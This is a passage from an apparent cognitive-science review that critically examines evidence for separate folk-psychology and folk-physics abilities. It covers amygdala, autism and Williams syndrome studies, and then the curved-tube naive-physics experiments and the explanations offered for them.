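Waytz and colleagues tested three more women, all with damage to the basolateral part of the amygdala, which exchanges signals with the visual areas of the brain. They used twelve films that Frederike Abell, Francesca Happé and Uta Frith had designed, each showing two triangles. In some films the triangles drift or bounce. In others they chase or fight, and in the most social ones a triangle tricks, coaxes or surprises its partner. The three women described the triangles in mental terms about as much as 14 comparison participants did (p = 0.16),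 though a test with only three patients could have missed a real difference. Their descriptions fitted the intended stories less well (p = 0.04). Still, unlike S.M., they readily talked about what the triangles were trying to do.

The paper's title comes from its other study, in which the same women rated how far various things have minds of their own. On average, they rated technology, a robot and gadgets that work predictably lower than 93 healthy women did. But when Waytz and colleagues drew random groups of three from the healthy women, between 8% and 18% of those groups gave lower ratings than the patients, depending on the item. Also, saying that a television has no mind of its own is not a sign of a deficit.

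A person with fairly good theory of mind can also describe the film without mentioning inner states. *Social cognition in a case of amnesia with neurodevelopmental mechanisms* reports on a man with severe memory loss who used no words for living things or inner states when he described the film. He was normal or only mildly impaired on several standard theory-of-mind tests.

None of these studies measured how well the patients could predict what objects will do, so the amygdala cases don't establish even one half of a double dissociation between folk psychology and folk physics.

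### What autistic viewers report

In 2000, Ami Klin showed the Heider–Simmel film to 20 autistic people, 20 people with Asperger syndrome and 20 others, all adolescents or adults of normal intelligence. The autistic and Asperger groups picked up about a quarter of the social elements in the story, and a third of what they said about the shapes was irrelevant to the plot. Verbal IQ did not account for this. The result matters because able autistic people often pass false-belief tests, in which the experimenter describes the situation and asks a direct question. In Klin's task, viewers have to notice the social situation unaided.

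Abell, Happé and Frith got a different result when they showed their triangle films to autistic children, also in 2000. The children used mental-state language about as often as other children with intellectual disabilities, but they often named the wrong mental state. The Transmitter's *Animated theory* reports a similar result from 2011, when autistic viewers used more expressive language than the comparison group but were less accurate. Many autistic viewers therefore see a story in such films, though not the one the film-makers intended. This makes "abolishes" too strong a word in Adolphs's summary of the research, which says that autism abolishes or reduces the social interpretation of these films.

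To score accuracy, researchers have to treat the film-makers' story as the correct one. The Transmitter's *People's perceptions of social animations don't always square with researchers' labels* describes a brain-imaging study in which ordinary viewers did not always see social events in animations that researchers had labelled social. So when an autistic viewer disagrees with the intended story, some ordinary viewers may sometimes disagree with it too. This makes the scores noisier, but it can't explain why autistic groups score lower on average than other groups scored against the same story.

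Autistic people also don't seem reluctant to see minds in things that aren't human. *Anthropomorphic tendencies in autism* (2021) notes that they have often done so at least as much as other people. It cites a study that used a test in which people have to notice that a character has said something tactless. People with more autistic traits did worse when the characters were human, but not reliably worse when the researchers replaced them with non-human equivalents. If their system for detecting minds were broken, they should have had trouble with both sets of characters.

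In 2006, Klin and Warren Jones extended the comparison to folk physics by adding a second film, in which similar shapes move like objects under physical forces. Autistic viewers again had difficulty finding the social meaning of the original film, but they did about as well as others at finding the physical meaning of the new one. The finding is useful because the two tasks are much more alike than a false-belief story and a page of lever diagrams. However, it is another single dissociation, and the social film may have had a more complicated plot.

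Other researchers have used much simpler animations and found less of a problem. In 2000, Dermot Bowler and Evelyne Thommen reported that autistic children could tell mechanical from intentional events about as well as other children. Congiu, Schlottmann and Ray (2010), in *Unimpaired Perception of Social and Physical Causality, but Impaired Perception of Animacy*, showed 14 short animations to able autistic children with an average age of 13 and a verbal mental age of nine and a half. In a "launch", one shape hits another, which then moves off. In a "reaction", a shape moves off before the other reaches it, as if running away. The children matched each animation to a picture representing physical causation, social causation or neither. They did about as well on both launches and reactions as typical children of the same verbal mental age.

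The autistic children had trouble recognizing when a square was moving like an animal, by stretching and contracting instead of sliding stiffly. Yet when the researchers prompted them to think of the squares as alive, they saw more social causation. Congiu and colleagues suggest that the children may use a strategy to compensate for the perceptual difficulty.

Congiu and colleagues also mention an earlier finding that younger autistic children did badly at recognizing launches. They suspect that attention or language was the cause, and think that the children grow out of the difficulty. But the finding deserves more discussion than it usually gets because, taken at face value, it shows a weakness in the most basic judgement of physical cause in the group whose folk physics is supposed to be spared.

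Choosing among three pictures after a two-shape event is far less demanding than following a two-and-a-half-minute plot and then retelling it. Autistic viewers mostly manage the simpler task but fall behind on the more complicated one. They may perceive agents normally but have trouble working out what agents think, or they may find long, unstructured stories hard in general. Klin and Jones's results with a physical film are some evidence against the second explanation.

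### Falling towers and hidden playmates

Williams syndrome results from the loss of about 28 genes from one copy of chromosome 7. People with it usually have a moderate intellectual disability and find it very hard to copy a pattern with blocks, but they are sociable, good at recognizing faces and often strikingly friendly. Kamps and colleagues tested 16 adults with the syndrome on two tasks. In both, they watched a six-second video and then chose between two answers. The physics task needed very little language, so that the adults' fluency could not hide a problem with physical reasoning.

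In the physics task, the camera circled an unstable tower of blocks. Half of the floor was red and half was green, and the participant had to say on which side the tower would fall. The participant first judged five practice towers, with a video of the actual collapse after each answer, and then 54 test towers without feedback. In the psychology task, the participant watched 28 videos, each showing a child playing with Lego at a table, and had to say whether the child was alone or playing with a friend outside the picture.

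Kamps and colleagues matched each adult with a typical child who had similar raw scores on a short test of verbal and non-verbal ability. They also tested 16 four-year-olds. They show the average scores only in a graph, so the percentages of correct answers below are rough estimates based on their confidence intervals. Guessing would give 50%.

| Group | Average age | Falling towers | Hidden playmates |
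|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with Williams syndrome (16) | 24 | 58% | 75% |
| Matched children (16) | 9 | 80% | 73% |
| Four-year-olds (16) | 4 | 59% | 57% |

The adults scored about 21 points lower than the matched children on the towers (95% confidence interval 14 to 29) and about the same on the playmates. Fourteen of the 16 adults scored lower in physics than in psychology, while 12 of the 16 matched children scored higher in physics. A difference this large between the groups would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.001).

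Kamps and colleagues checked that the adults had understood the tower task. All of them passed the practice phase. The test also included six towers that were obviously about to fall one way, and the adults got 84% of these right. Five adults did no better than chance on the test as a whole, but the result held when they were excluded. It also held when the analysis included only the eight adults who got all six obvious towers right.

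Kamps and colleagues added the four-year-olds for another purpose, but the children's results also help rule out a single general ability, without any data from autistic people. Typical children improve a good deal on both tasks between four and nine, so both tasks can register differences in ability over that range. The adults with Williams syndrome did as well as the four-year-olds on the towers and as well as the nine-year-olds on the playmates. A single general ability would have to be at a four-year-old's level and a nine-year-old's level at once.

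Kamps and colleagues included the four-year-olds to answer Karmiloff-Smith's objection that people with Williams syndrome may do the same tasks by different means. They divided the towers into easy, medium and hard. The adults with Williams syndrome and the nine-year-olds both did worst on the hard towers, and the pattern across difficulty levels did not differ reliably between the adults and either group of children. Kamps and colleagues infer that the adults use a similar but less developed mechanism.

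This only partly answers the objection. With 16 people in each group, a difference in pattern would have to be large to show up. Hard towers are also nearly balanced, so they would be difficult for anyone, whether they imagined the tower falling or just judged which side looked heavier.

### Physics or space

The more damaging objection is that the tower task requires spatial ability, which the playmate task hardly does. Besides their trouble with block patterns, people with Williams syndrome do badly at remembering locations, guiding their hands by sight and tracking several moving objects. Someone with those difficulties might well fail to predict a tower's fall even with a good understanding of weight and support.

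Kamps and colleagues reply that people with the syndrome perceive arrangements of objects about as well as others of the same mental age. They can see a large letter made out of small ones, they experience the usual visual illusions, and they can tell which way a cloud of dots is moving. So they probably see the tower correctly. But the camera went all the way round the tower, so participants also had to combine several views and remember the result, and Williams syndrome impairs spatial memory.

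Kamps and colleagues also consider whether the adults might have a general difficulty in *predicting* spatial arrangements. They answer that building a pattern involves thinking about where things go, while predicting a fall involves thinking about mass and gravity. The content does differ, but that does not show a difference in mechanism, which is what the experiment set out to establish. Kamps and colleagues support their answer with brain imaging in which certain regions responded more to physical prediction than to social prediction. Maione and Liu's scans weaken that support, because such regions responded just as much to a hard spatial memory task.

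A spatial control task would have helped a lot. The researchers could have shown the same videos and asked, for instance, whether more blocks stood over the red half or the green half. If the adults had answered correctly and still failed to predict the falls, their difficulty would seem to be with physics. Kamps and colleagues themselves call for a wider range of physical tasks and more closely matched non-physical ones.

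Kamps and colleagues suggest that people with Williams syndrome may be less drawn to the physical world and so learn less about it, which could explain even a real weakness in folk physics. Baron-Cohen applies the same reasoning in the other direction when he proposes that autistic children become experts on objects through practice. The suggestion about Williams syndrome fits a single general learning system as well as it fits separate systems for people and objects.

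### Whether folk psychology is spared in Williams syndrome

Kamps and colleagues describe social abilities in Williams syndrome as relatively spared. Among the evidence they cite is a 2000 paper on theory of mind by Helen Tager-Flusberg and Kate Sullivan, which reached a less favourable conclusion. Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan compared children with Williams syndrome to children with Prader–Willi syndrome (another genetic condition) and children with other intellectual disabilities, all of similar age, IQ and language ability. The children with Williams syndrome did no better than the others on false-belief tests or at explaining why people act as they do.

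Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan proposed that theory of mind has two components, one for perceiving people's mental states directly from their faces, voices and movements, and one for reasoning about what they believe. They argued that Williams syndrome spares the perceptual component but not the reasoning component.

The playmate task is perceptual, because a participant can do it by noticing glances, pauses and smiles, without considering what the child in the video believes. The result therefore shows that adults with Williams syndrome are as good as nine-year-olds at detecting a playmate, but not that they would predict where Sally will look for her marble.

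### Children at risk of psychosis, and patients who cannot choose a tool

In *Intuitive physics and intuitive psychology (“theory of mind”) in offspring of mothers with psychoses*, Maróthi and Kéri (2014) gave both of the Cambridge group's 2001 tests to three groups of children aged about ten and a half. Of these children, 28 had mothers with schizophrenia, 23 had mothers with bipolar disorder with psychotic symptoms, and 29 had no family history of psychosis. One advantage over the 2001 study is that every child took both tests and an IQ test.

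The children of mothers with bipolar disorder did as well as the comparison children. The children of mothers with schizophrenia did worse on the Eyes Test (p < 0.005) and on the physics test, where the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05). Their average IQ was about five points lower. After Maróthi and Kéri allowed for IQ, the groups still differed on the Eyes Test but no longer differed reliably on the physics test. They concluded that these children are impaired in understanding mental states but not physical causes.

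The data don't support that contrast. By a rough calculation from the reported statistics, the children of mothers with schizophrenia scored about 0.85 standard deviations below the comparison children on the Eyes Test and 0.5 below them on the physics test. A dissociation requires the two gaps to differ from each other, and Maróthi and Kéri found no significant difference between them (p = 0.6). Two gaps can be practically the same size even if one is statistically significant and the other just misses significance. The results are compatible with a mild, general disadvantage that affects both tests.

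Brain damage in adults provides more convincing cases of lost mechanical understanding. In 1998, Georg Goldenberg and Sonja Hagmann asked patients to pick one of three unfamiliar tools and use it to lift a wooden cylinder out of a socket. Patients could not rely on memory, so they had to work out from the shapes which tool would hook on to the cylinder. Many patients with damage to the left side of the brain chose the wrong tool, while those with damage to the right side mostly chose correctly.

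John Hodges and colleagues studied people with semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of words and things. Some of these patients no longer knew what a familiar tool was for but could still solve problems with unfamiliar tools. So mechanical reasoning seems separable from remembered facts about objects.

Goldenberg and Hagmann did not test their patients' understanding of other people, so their results don't establish whether folk physics is separable from folk psychology. Many of the patients had lost so much language that an ordinary false-belief story would have been useless as a test. In 2000, Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal avoided this problem by using theory-of-mind tests that required very little language. They tested a man who could hardly produce or understand a sentence after left-sided brain damage, and he passed. But he was also good at reasoning about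 physical causes, so he isn't an example of spared folk psychology with damaged folk physics.

Waytz and colleagues cite research in which damage to the right half of the brain made people less likely to describe animated shapes in human terms. No patient in that research or in Goldenberg and Hagmann's study took both kinds of test, so nobody knows whether the people who chose the wrong tool would have described the shapes normally. The two results together therefore don't establish that the left side of the brain understands machines and the right side understands people.

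### Whether the halves fit together

Kamps and colleagues say that autism and Williams syndrome together make "an effective double dissociation", but the two groups took different tests. Even if both groups had lost the same amount of a single general ability, the group given the harder psychology test would seem to have trouble understanding minds, and the group given the harder physics test would seem to have trouble understanding objects.

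The tests given to the two groups differed in kind as well as difficulty. The strongest results from autistic people concern false beliefs, while the adults with Williams syndrome only had to notice whether a child had company. In the physical tests, autistic people ordered pictures of mechanical events and worked out the movements of levers, while the adults with Williams syndrome predicted the fall of towers. If Tager-Flusberg and Sullivan are right, autistic children and children with Williams syndrome may both do badly on the Sally–Anne test, the measure researchers have used most, and the two conditions would then not be opposites on that measure. A true double dissociation would need the same pair of tests, one physical and one psychological, to give opposite results in the two groups.

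Each group on its own provides strong evidence against a single general ability: the comparison of adults with Williams syndrome with four- and nine-year-olds, and the original Sally–Anne experiment, in which autistic children did much worse than children with lower mental ages. These results don't establish which abilities are separate. In Williams syndrome, they may be spatial prediction and the perception of social cues. In autism, the separate ability may be understanding beliefs, or understanding both beliefs and misleading signs.

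Anyone who uses dissociations to separate folk psychology from folk physics also has to accept the dissociations within each. Williams syndrome may separate seeing that people are interacting from reasoning about what they believe, just as semantic dementia separates solving a mechanical problem from knowing what a hammer is for. By the standard Greene and Cohen's argument needs, the evidence favours several abilities at least as strongly as it favours two.

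## The curved-tube experiments

Greene and Cohen's only evidence about folk physics in ordinary adults is the mistake about the ball and the curved tube, and they give no figures for how many people make it. Since 1980, researchers have given the problem to preschoolers, students, aerospace staff and physics teachers. The share of wrong answers ranged from under a tenth in some samples to more than half in others.

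### What the ball does

A ball shot through a curved tube lying flat on a table follows a curved path because the outer wall keeps pushing it towards the centre of the curve. NSTA, an American association of science teachers, explains the same effect with a marble on a circular track. Once the marble leaves the track, nothing pushes it towards the centre, so it rolls in a straight line until something slows it or turns it aside. The ball likewise leaves the tube along the tangent to the curve, which is the direction it was moving as it came out.

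Suppose the ball moves at 2 metres per second and the tube has a radius of 0.5 metres. To keep the ball on the curve, the wall has to give it a sideways acceleration of

a = v² / r = 2² / 0.5 = 8 m/s²

This acceleration is about four fifths that of a falling stone, and it drops to zero at the mouth of the tube. Ignoring friction, the ball then rolls half a metre in a straight line over the next quarter of a second. If it had kept to the tube's curve at the same speed, it would have covered the same distance but turned through one radian, or about 57 degrees.

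| Path | Distance forward after 0.25 seconds | Distance to the side |
|---|---|---|
| Straight (what happens) | 0.50 m | 0 |
| Curved (the common mistake) | 0.5 × sin 1 = 0.42 m | 0.5 × (1 − cos 1) = 0.23 m |

The two positions are about 24 centimetres apart, which anyone could see. But after the ball has rolled 10 centimetres, the two paths are only about a centimetre apart, so someone who saw only the start of the motion could easily miss the difference.

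In the University of Maryland's lecture demonstration *Trajectory from Spiral*, the lecturer blows a small ball bearing through a spiral hose towards five targets, and the students predict which one it will hit.

### The 1980 study

McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980) reported the experiment that made the problem famous in *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces*. They gave 47 university students diagrams of objects moving along curves and asked them to draw what would happen once the tube or string no longer held the object to its curve. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics*, a news report from the same year, 15 of the students had never studied physics, 22 had taken one high-school course and 10 had taken at least one college course.

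Jennings and Davies (2017), in *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief*, reused the spiral diagram. They told students that the diagram showed the tube from above, and that a metal ball goes in at the end marked with an arrow and shoots out of the other end. The students had to draw the path the ball would follow after leaving the tube. When Robertson, Goodhew and Heron (2022), in *Impetus-Force-Like Drawings May Be Less Common Than You Think*, copied the 1980 method as closely as they could, they counted every curved path as a mistake, however slight the curve.

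| Problem in the 1980 study | Students who drew a curved path |
|---|---|
| C-shaped tube | 33% |
| Spiral tube | 51% |
| Ball whirled on a string that breaks | 30% |

The right answer is a straight line each time, for the same reason, but the same students were much more likely to draw a curve for the spiral than for the C. The amount of bending in the tube therefore affected their answers, though it should not have. Writers who cite the study usually quote the spiral's 51%, the highest of the three figures. With only 47 students, the 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from about 37% to 65%.

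Studying physics reduced the number of curved answers but did not eliminate them. Jennings and Davies put the average share of curved answers in the 1980 study at 36%, and at 49% among students with no physics, which implies about 30% among the 32 who had taken a course. In interviews, some students explained that the tube gives the ball a curving "momentum" that later runs out, much as in medieval impetus theory.

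### Children, men and women

Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986), in *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, asked children between 4 and 12 and college students to draw the ball's path. Preschoolers and kindergartners did as well as the college students, while schoolchildren did worse than both, so accuracy plotted against age forms a U. If the mistake came from too little experience of moving objects, it should become steadily rarer with age.

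A second experiment by Kaiser and colleagues counted against the idea that four-year-olds draw a straight line because it is easier to draw, or because they draw one whatever the question.

The dip in the middle of the U may be caused by the drawing task rather than by something about the children. In *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985) had people pick the right path from several instead of drawing one. Fifth-graders (about ten or eleven years old) chose much as adult men did and showed no preference for the kinds of curve that impetus theory predicts. In preliminary work, Andrea diSessa and Globerson similarly found that differences between age groups disappeared when people judged whether a simulated path looked plausible.

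Men did better than women in the 1985 study, and physics lessons did not explain the difference. When the pictures did not move, women chose the curved path more often than any other.

### Water, balls and bullets

Kaiser, Jonides and Alexander (1986), in *Intuitive reasoning about abstract and familiar physics problems*, tested whether people get a motion problem right when they have seen something like it. They stopped 80 students in the hallway of a classroom building at the University of Michigan and showed them a clear plastic tube, fixed to a flat board, that coiled around one and a half times. One question was about a ball bearing rolling out of the tube, something hardly anyone has tried. The other was about water from a hose connected to the same tube, a more familiar case because most people have held a garden hose. Students drew their answers on paper placed at the tube's mouth.

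The scoring was more lenient than in 1980, since a path could bend by up to 10 degrees and still count as straight. Even so, only 31 of the 80 students (39%) were right about the ball, while 53 (66%) were right about the water. Twenty-two of the 40 men got the ball problem right, compared with 9 of the 40 women.

Answering the water question first may have helped students see that the ball, like the water, would go straight. Among students who got the water right, 58% of those who answered the water question first were also right about the ball, compared with 37% of those who started with the ball. With about 26 students in each group, the difference was not significant, but it was large enough to leave open whether the order mattered.

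A second experiment made it look much less likely that the easier problem helps with the harder one. This time 81 women also answered a question about a rifle with a curved barrel, which many people feel they know from cartoons. According to the table of results, 19 of the 42 who did the familiar problems first were right about the ball (45%), as were 20 of the 39 who did the ball problem first (51%). One student, who had taken two years of high school physics and got As, explained that bullets always go straight and that water comes out straight however twisted the hose is, but imagined the ball following the curve of the tube.

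The second experiment also shows that the error rate can change a lot between nearly identical experiments. In the first, 23% of the Michigan women were right about the ball, compared with 48% in the second. Both experiments used the same tube at the same university, and about half of each group had studied physics. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.007). The first group came from a hallway and the second from a pool of volunteers for psychology experiments, and the second group knew they would make three predictions, but it is hard to see why either difference would roughly double the proportion of right answers.

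### Moving pictures

A diagram might mislead people who would recognize the right motion if they saw it. In the 1985 study by Kaiser and colleagues, adults chose the correct path more often when they watched the ball move along each possible path than when they looked at still drawings. No man who saw the moving versions preferred an impetus-like curve, though some women still chose a curved path. Telling people to imagine the motion while they looked at a still picture did not help.

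Two other studies found no such benefit. In 1983, McCloskey and Kohl had students choose among six paths. Some saw only a diagram, some saw a ball circling on a screen, and some saw it leave the circle along each path. Jennings and Davies report that the three groups did not differ significantly.

Cooke and Breedin (1994), in *Constructing naive theories of motion on the fly*, tested 40 students from Rice University and 20 employees of NASA's Johnson Space Center and an aerospace contractor. Each person answered three versions of the tube problem, either from an animation or from a still picture. Animation made no significant difference, but 165 of the 180 answers were right, which left little room for one. The study is therefore a weak challenge to the 1985 result. McCloskey and Kohl's study is a stronger one, and its conflict with the 1985 result remains unresolved.

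The high score in Cooke and Breedin's study is the more surprising result. The sample included people who work with spacecraft, but they don't fully explain the score, because people who had never taken a college physics course with a laboratory gave the right answer 78 times out of 90. The scoring may be part of the explanation. Half of the participants drew their answers, and two judges matched each drawing to the most similar of four ready-made paths, one of which was straight. A slightly bent line could therefore count as straight, whereas it would have been a mistake under the 1980 rule. But the participants who chose a path instead of drawing one did about equally well, and their answers needed no interpretation.

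### Pushing and catching

McCloskey and Kohl also gave people a physical task, which was to push a puck through a gently curved channel. A straight push would get it through. According to Jennings and Davies, a quarter of the participants behaved as if they thought a curving push would make the puck go on curving. Dye (2013), in *Curvilinear Impetus Bias*, gives the figure as a third. By either count, a sizeable minority made the mistake when handling a real object, so it is hard to dismiss as a quirk of pencil-and-paper tests.

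Pushing a puck still gives people time to plan. Jennings and Davies wanted a task that left no time for that, so they asked students to catch the ball. They divided 69 students at Carleton University in Ottawa into three groups:

- 24 students drew the path on the 1980 spiral diagram.
- 23 students sat beside a real spiral tube and chose from six paths drawn on a large sheet at its mouth.
- 22 students sat beside the same tube and tried to catch a metal ball as it came out. They had to wait until it passed a red mark, so that they would move late and fast, and then reach straight ahead.

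A camera above the table recorded where the catchers put their hands. An answer counted as correct if the knuckle of the index finger was within an inch of the ball's true path.

The catchers did best. Of those who drew, 62.5% were wrong, a higher share than in 1980. The students who chose a path beside the real tube did worst, which Jennings and Davies had not expected. So having a real object present is not enough to correct the mistake. The Michigan students had already shown this when they drew their curves at the mouth of a real tube.

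The catching result is promising but shaky, partly because the groups faced different standards. Any curve drawn on paper counted as a mistake, while a catcher could be off by an inch on either side. A ball that kept to the curve of the spiral, which was 44 centimetres across, would still be within an inch of the straight line after 10 centimetres, so a student who expected the ball to curve but reached for it close to the tube would have scored as correct. Jennings and Davies also compare each pair of groups, but no single set of scores could produce all three of the results they report. The order of the groups is more trustworthy than the size of the differences between them.

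### Before and after a physics course

Physics teachers were interested in the 1980 study mainly because so many of the students who answered incorrectly had taken physics. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the influence of this research on education as huge and reports that teachers still see finding and removing wrong ideas as their first task.

Donley and Ashcraft (1992), in *The methodology of testing naive beliefs in the physics classroom*, object that the early studies could not show whether teaching works, because they did not establish how students would have answered without it. Most tested students once, after a course, and treated every mistake as a failure of the course. Others compared students who had chosen physics with students who had not, but the two groups may have differed before the first lecture.

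Donley taught laboratory classes at Cleveland State University, so he and Ashcraft could do this with an ordinary introductory course. Some classes took the test in week 2 and others in week 7, just after the lectures on motion. Because different students took the test each time, practice could not explain an improvement.

| Spiral problem | Students | Right | Drew the usual curve |
|---|---|---|---|
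| Before the lectures | 37 | 54% | 24% |
| After the lectures | 51 | 84.5% | 6% |

This is a large improvement for a few weeks of ordinary teaching, and none of the course exercises used the test problems. The rate of the mistake about the ball on a string also fell from 46% to 27%. In a later year, Donley and Ashcraft replaced the drawings with a multiple-choice test. Scores on its two questions about curved motion rose from 31% to 57% in the introductory course, and from 46% to 83% in a more advanced one.

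The gain may not last, since the second test came within a week or so of the lectures. The table also shows that 46% of the students failed to give the right answer before the lectures, but only about half of those drew the ball continuing round the curve. Studies that report only how many people were wrong may therefore exaggerate how many believe the ball keeps curving.

Small groups gave erratic results. Nineteen psychology students with no college physics scored 75% on the spiral, well above the physics students' score before their lectures, though the difference was not significant. All eight psychology professors who took the test got the spiral right, as did six of the seven physics professors. Dye later tested physics teachers on a similar spiral and found that they generally drew the ball going straight.

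### The repetition of 2022

Robertson and colleagues were looking for useful ideas in students' answers when they noticed that mistakes of this kind were rarer than the old papers had led them to expect. They then counted the mistakes in answers to three classic questions. The students were in introductory physics courses at six American universities and had already been taught the relevant physics. The curved-tube question, which used the 1980 drawings with small changes to format and wording, received 214 answers.

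To be fair to the earlier research, Robertson and colleagues counted a drawing as a mistake if either of two coders thought it was one. The coders agreed on 98.5% of drawings. Students still drew curved paths less often than in 1980, and the rate varied between groups. The other two questions gave the same result. One asked students to draw the forces on a swinging pendulum. In a 1990 study, 63% of students had added a sideways force that does not exist. On the most generous count, 14.5% now did so overall, ranging from 4.5% at one university to 36.8% in a course at another.

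Robertson and colleagues consider several reasons:

- The mistake may never have been as common as people inferred from a few small studies. They think this somewhat unlikely, because so many physics teachers recognize it from their own students.
- Fewer students may now arrive at university with the idea.
- Teaching may have improved. All the courses in their study drew on research into how students misunderstand physics, including the research that began with the curved tube.

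They doubt that their changes to the questions made much difference. They add that if a clearer question were enough to remove the mistake, that would show that people don't hold the idea firmly.

Their sample probably had too many wealthy and Asian students and too few Black and Latino students to represent the country, as they acknowledge. The comparison with 1980 is also imperfect because everyone in the new study had just covered forces and motion, while 15 of the 47 students in 1980 had never studied physics and others may have done so years before. Donley and Ashcraft's students make a better comparison, and only 6% of them drew the curve after their lectures in the late 1980s. Students fresh from a physics course already had a low rate then, so the new result is not good evidence that young people's ideas about motion have changed since 1980. Jennings and Davies's results also count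 against a steady decline in errors, since most of the students who drew the path for them in 2015 and 2016 got it wrong.

### Whether the error is universal

All the adults in the table below answered a question about a ball leaving a spiral tube, but some studies counted only curved paths, while others counted every wrong answer.

| Study | People | Task | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCloskey and colleagues | 47 students | Draw on a diagram | 51% curved |
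| Kaiser and colleagues, first experiment | 80 students | Draw beside a real tube | 61% wrong |
| Kaiser and colleagues, second experiment | 81 women students | Draw beside a real tube | 52% wrong |
| Donley and Ashcraft | 37 students before lectures | Draw on a diagram | 24% curved |
| Donley and Ashcraft | 51 students after lectures | Draw on a diagram | 6% curved |
| Cooke and Breedin | 60 students and aerospace staff | Draw or choose a path | 8% wrong |
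| Jennings and Davies | 24 students | Draw on a diagram | 62.5% curved |

The mistake is not universal, if "universal" means that nearly everyone makes it. Even in the worst of these samples, more than a third of people got the answer right, and in 1980 about two thirds drew a straight line for the C-shaped tube. People who make the mistake also don't make it consistently, since many of the students who predicted a curved path for the ball predicted a straight one for the water. Greene and Cohen's "many people" is accurate for students who have not just taken a physics course. To support a claim about how people in general expect objects to move, the error rate would have to be roughly the same across samples, and for this problem it is not.

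"Universal" could also mean that some people in every society make the mistake. In 1980, The Christian Science Monitor concluded nearly the opposite, that a medieval idea had survived in Western culture long after science gave it up. The adult results in the table can't show which view is right, because all the adults were studying or working in the United States or Canada.

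## Why people expect the ball to curve, and what this shows about folk physics

Greene and Cohen infer from the curved-tube error that people use an implicit theory to interpret what they see of the physical world. Psychologists have proposed several other explanations for the error, and some would make it poor evidence for a system that deals only with objects. For example, people might expect the ball to curve because they generally expect patterns to continue, or because they know how people run.

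### Impetus theory

Michael McCloskey attributed the error to people's belief in a naive version of impetus theory, which philosophers taught in the Middle Ages. According to this theory, whatever sets an object moving gives it an internal force, or impetus, that keeps it going. The impetus gradually runs out, so the object slows down and stops. A ball that travels round a curved tube would acquire a curved impetus and keep curving after it comes out, though its path might straighten as the impetus fades.

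Impetus theory works quite well in everyday life. If you push a box across a floor, it slides a short way and stops, and a harder push sends it further. Newton's explanation involves friction and the mass of the box, but someone who thinks a push wears off will predict much the same thing with less effort. Few people ever need to know where a ball goes after leaving a spiral tube, so they have little chance to discover that the theory fails there.

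The most direct evidence for the theory is what people say. Cooke and Breedin recount that McCloskey asked 13 people to think aloud while they solved motion problems, interviewed them at length and concluded that 11 of them held an impetus theory. Dye adds that students in the 1980 study who drew a curve for the tube also tended to draw one for the ball on a string, as we would expect if the same belief led to both answers.

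Some experiments in which nobody mentions force also support impetus theory. People who watch a moving square vanish from a screen usually remember it as having travelled slightly further than it did, an effect called representational momentum. In 2001, Timothy Hubbard and colleagues found that this shift was smaller when another square had knocked the first one into motion, as if viewers expected the first square to stop soon. Hubbard later found a larger shift when the other square stayed in contact and kept pushing, which should continually renew the impetus. But these squares moved in straight lines, so the results don't show that anyone believes in curved impetus.

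Another argument is that when a moving ball hits a stationary one, people tend to say that the moving ball exerts the force, although by Newton's third law each ball pushes equally hard on the other. A group that includes Michael Waldmann, a psychologist at the University of Göttingen, has built a mathematical model in which impetus passes from one object to the other, making the forces unequal in the way people describe. Vicovaro (2023) reports in *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* that this bias shrinks but doesn't disappear when people see realistic spheres instead of abstract shapes.

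The main difficulty for impetus theory is that people apply it unevenly. A general theory ought to cover everything that comes out of a curved tube, yet many of the Michigan students who expected the ball to curve expected the water to go straight. Students in 1980 also drew curves more often for the spiral than for the C-shaped tube. The theory could explain this second difference if a longer bend gives the ball more impetus, but it wouldn't explain why the water gets none.

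### Answers put together on the spot

Cooke and Breedin think 13 interviews are weak evidence for attributing a theory to people in general. They propose that people construct an answer "on the fly" from the details of the problem and whatever relevant knowledge comes to mind. A curve is the most prominent part of the usual diagram, and continuing it makes a neat figure.

To test this, Cooke and Breedin changed details that make no difference to the physics. In one version of the tube problem they added a straight section at the start of the tube, and in another they turned the drawing so that the mouth pointed down the page. They made similar changes to problems about a ball rolling off a cliff, a pendulum whose string breaks and a rocket in space. People's predictions and explanations both varied with how the problem looked and how they had to answer, and Cooke and Breedin found little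 sign of impetus theory in either. However, nearly all the participants got the tube problem right, so the study is better evidence about mistakes on the other problems.

Andrea diSessa reached a similar view from long interviews with physics students. He argued that people have many small pieces of physical knowledge, such as the idea that all motion dies away, and use different pieces for different problems. A student's answer about a ball can therefore resemble medieval physics even if the same student's answer about a hose resembles Newton's. The weakness of this account is that some piece will fit almost any answer, unless researchers can predict which piece people will use for a given problem.

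McLaren, Wood and McLaren (2013), in *Naïve Physics*, suggest that people recall events that look like the one in the problem, expect the motion to continue as it did then, and invent a justification afterwards. Impetus theorists say that people expect a carried object to fall straight down when released, because it has no impetus of its own, and expect an object that was moving freely to continue forwards as it falls. McLaren and colleagues therefore looked for familiar scenes that might lead people to the opposite answers, and gave eight problems to psychology students at the University of Exeter.

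| Problem | Type of motion | Straight down or backwards | Some forward motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird drops an ice cream | carried | 25 | 11 |
| Plane drops a crate | carried | 30 | 6 |
| Swinging monkey drops a banana | carried | 16 | 20 |
| Cricket bowler lets go of the ball | carried | 4 | 32 |
| Cannonball fired off a cliff | free | 3 | 33 |
| Skier reaches a crevasse | free | 0 | 36 |
| Skateboarder drops into a half-pipe | free | 25 | 11 |
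| Water goes over a cliff | free | 5 | 31 |

McLaren and colleagues expected students' answers to the monkey, bowler, skateboarder and waterfall problems to contradict impetus theory. Only the answers about the bowler and the skateboarder clearly did, and neither problem is a fair test. A bowler's arm throws the ball forwards, so someone who believes in impetus should also expect it to go forwards. The skateboarder rolls down a ramp instead of falling through the air. McLaren and colleagues say they tested 27 students, but their results contain 36 answers to each problem.

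The students' explanations are more informative. One said of the bowler's ball, "From my experience of ball games, they don't just drop downwards." People evidently use remembered cases, as the Michigan students did with the garden hose. But McLaren and colleagues did not test the curved tube, and it is hard to say which memory would lead people to expect a ball to curve there.

### A tendency to extend curves

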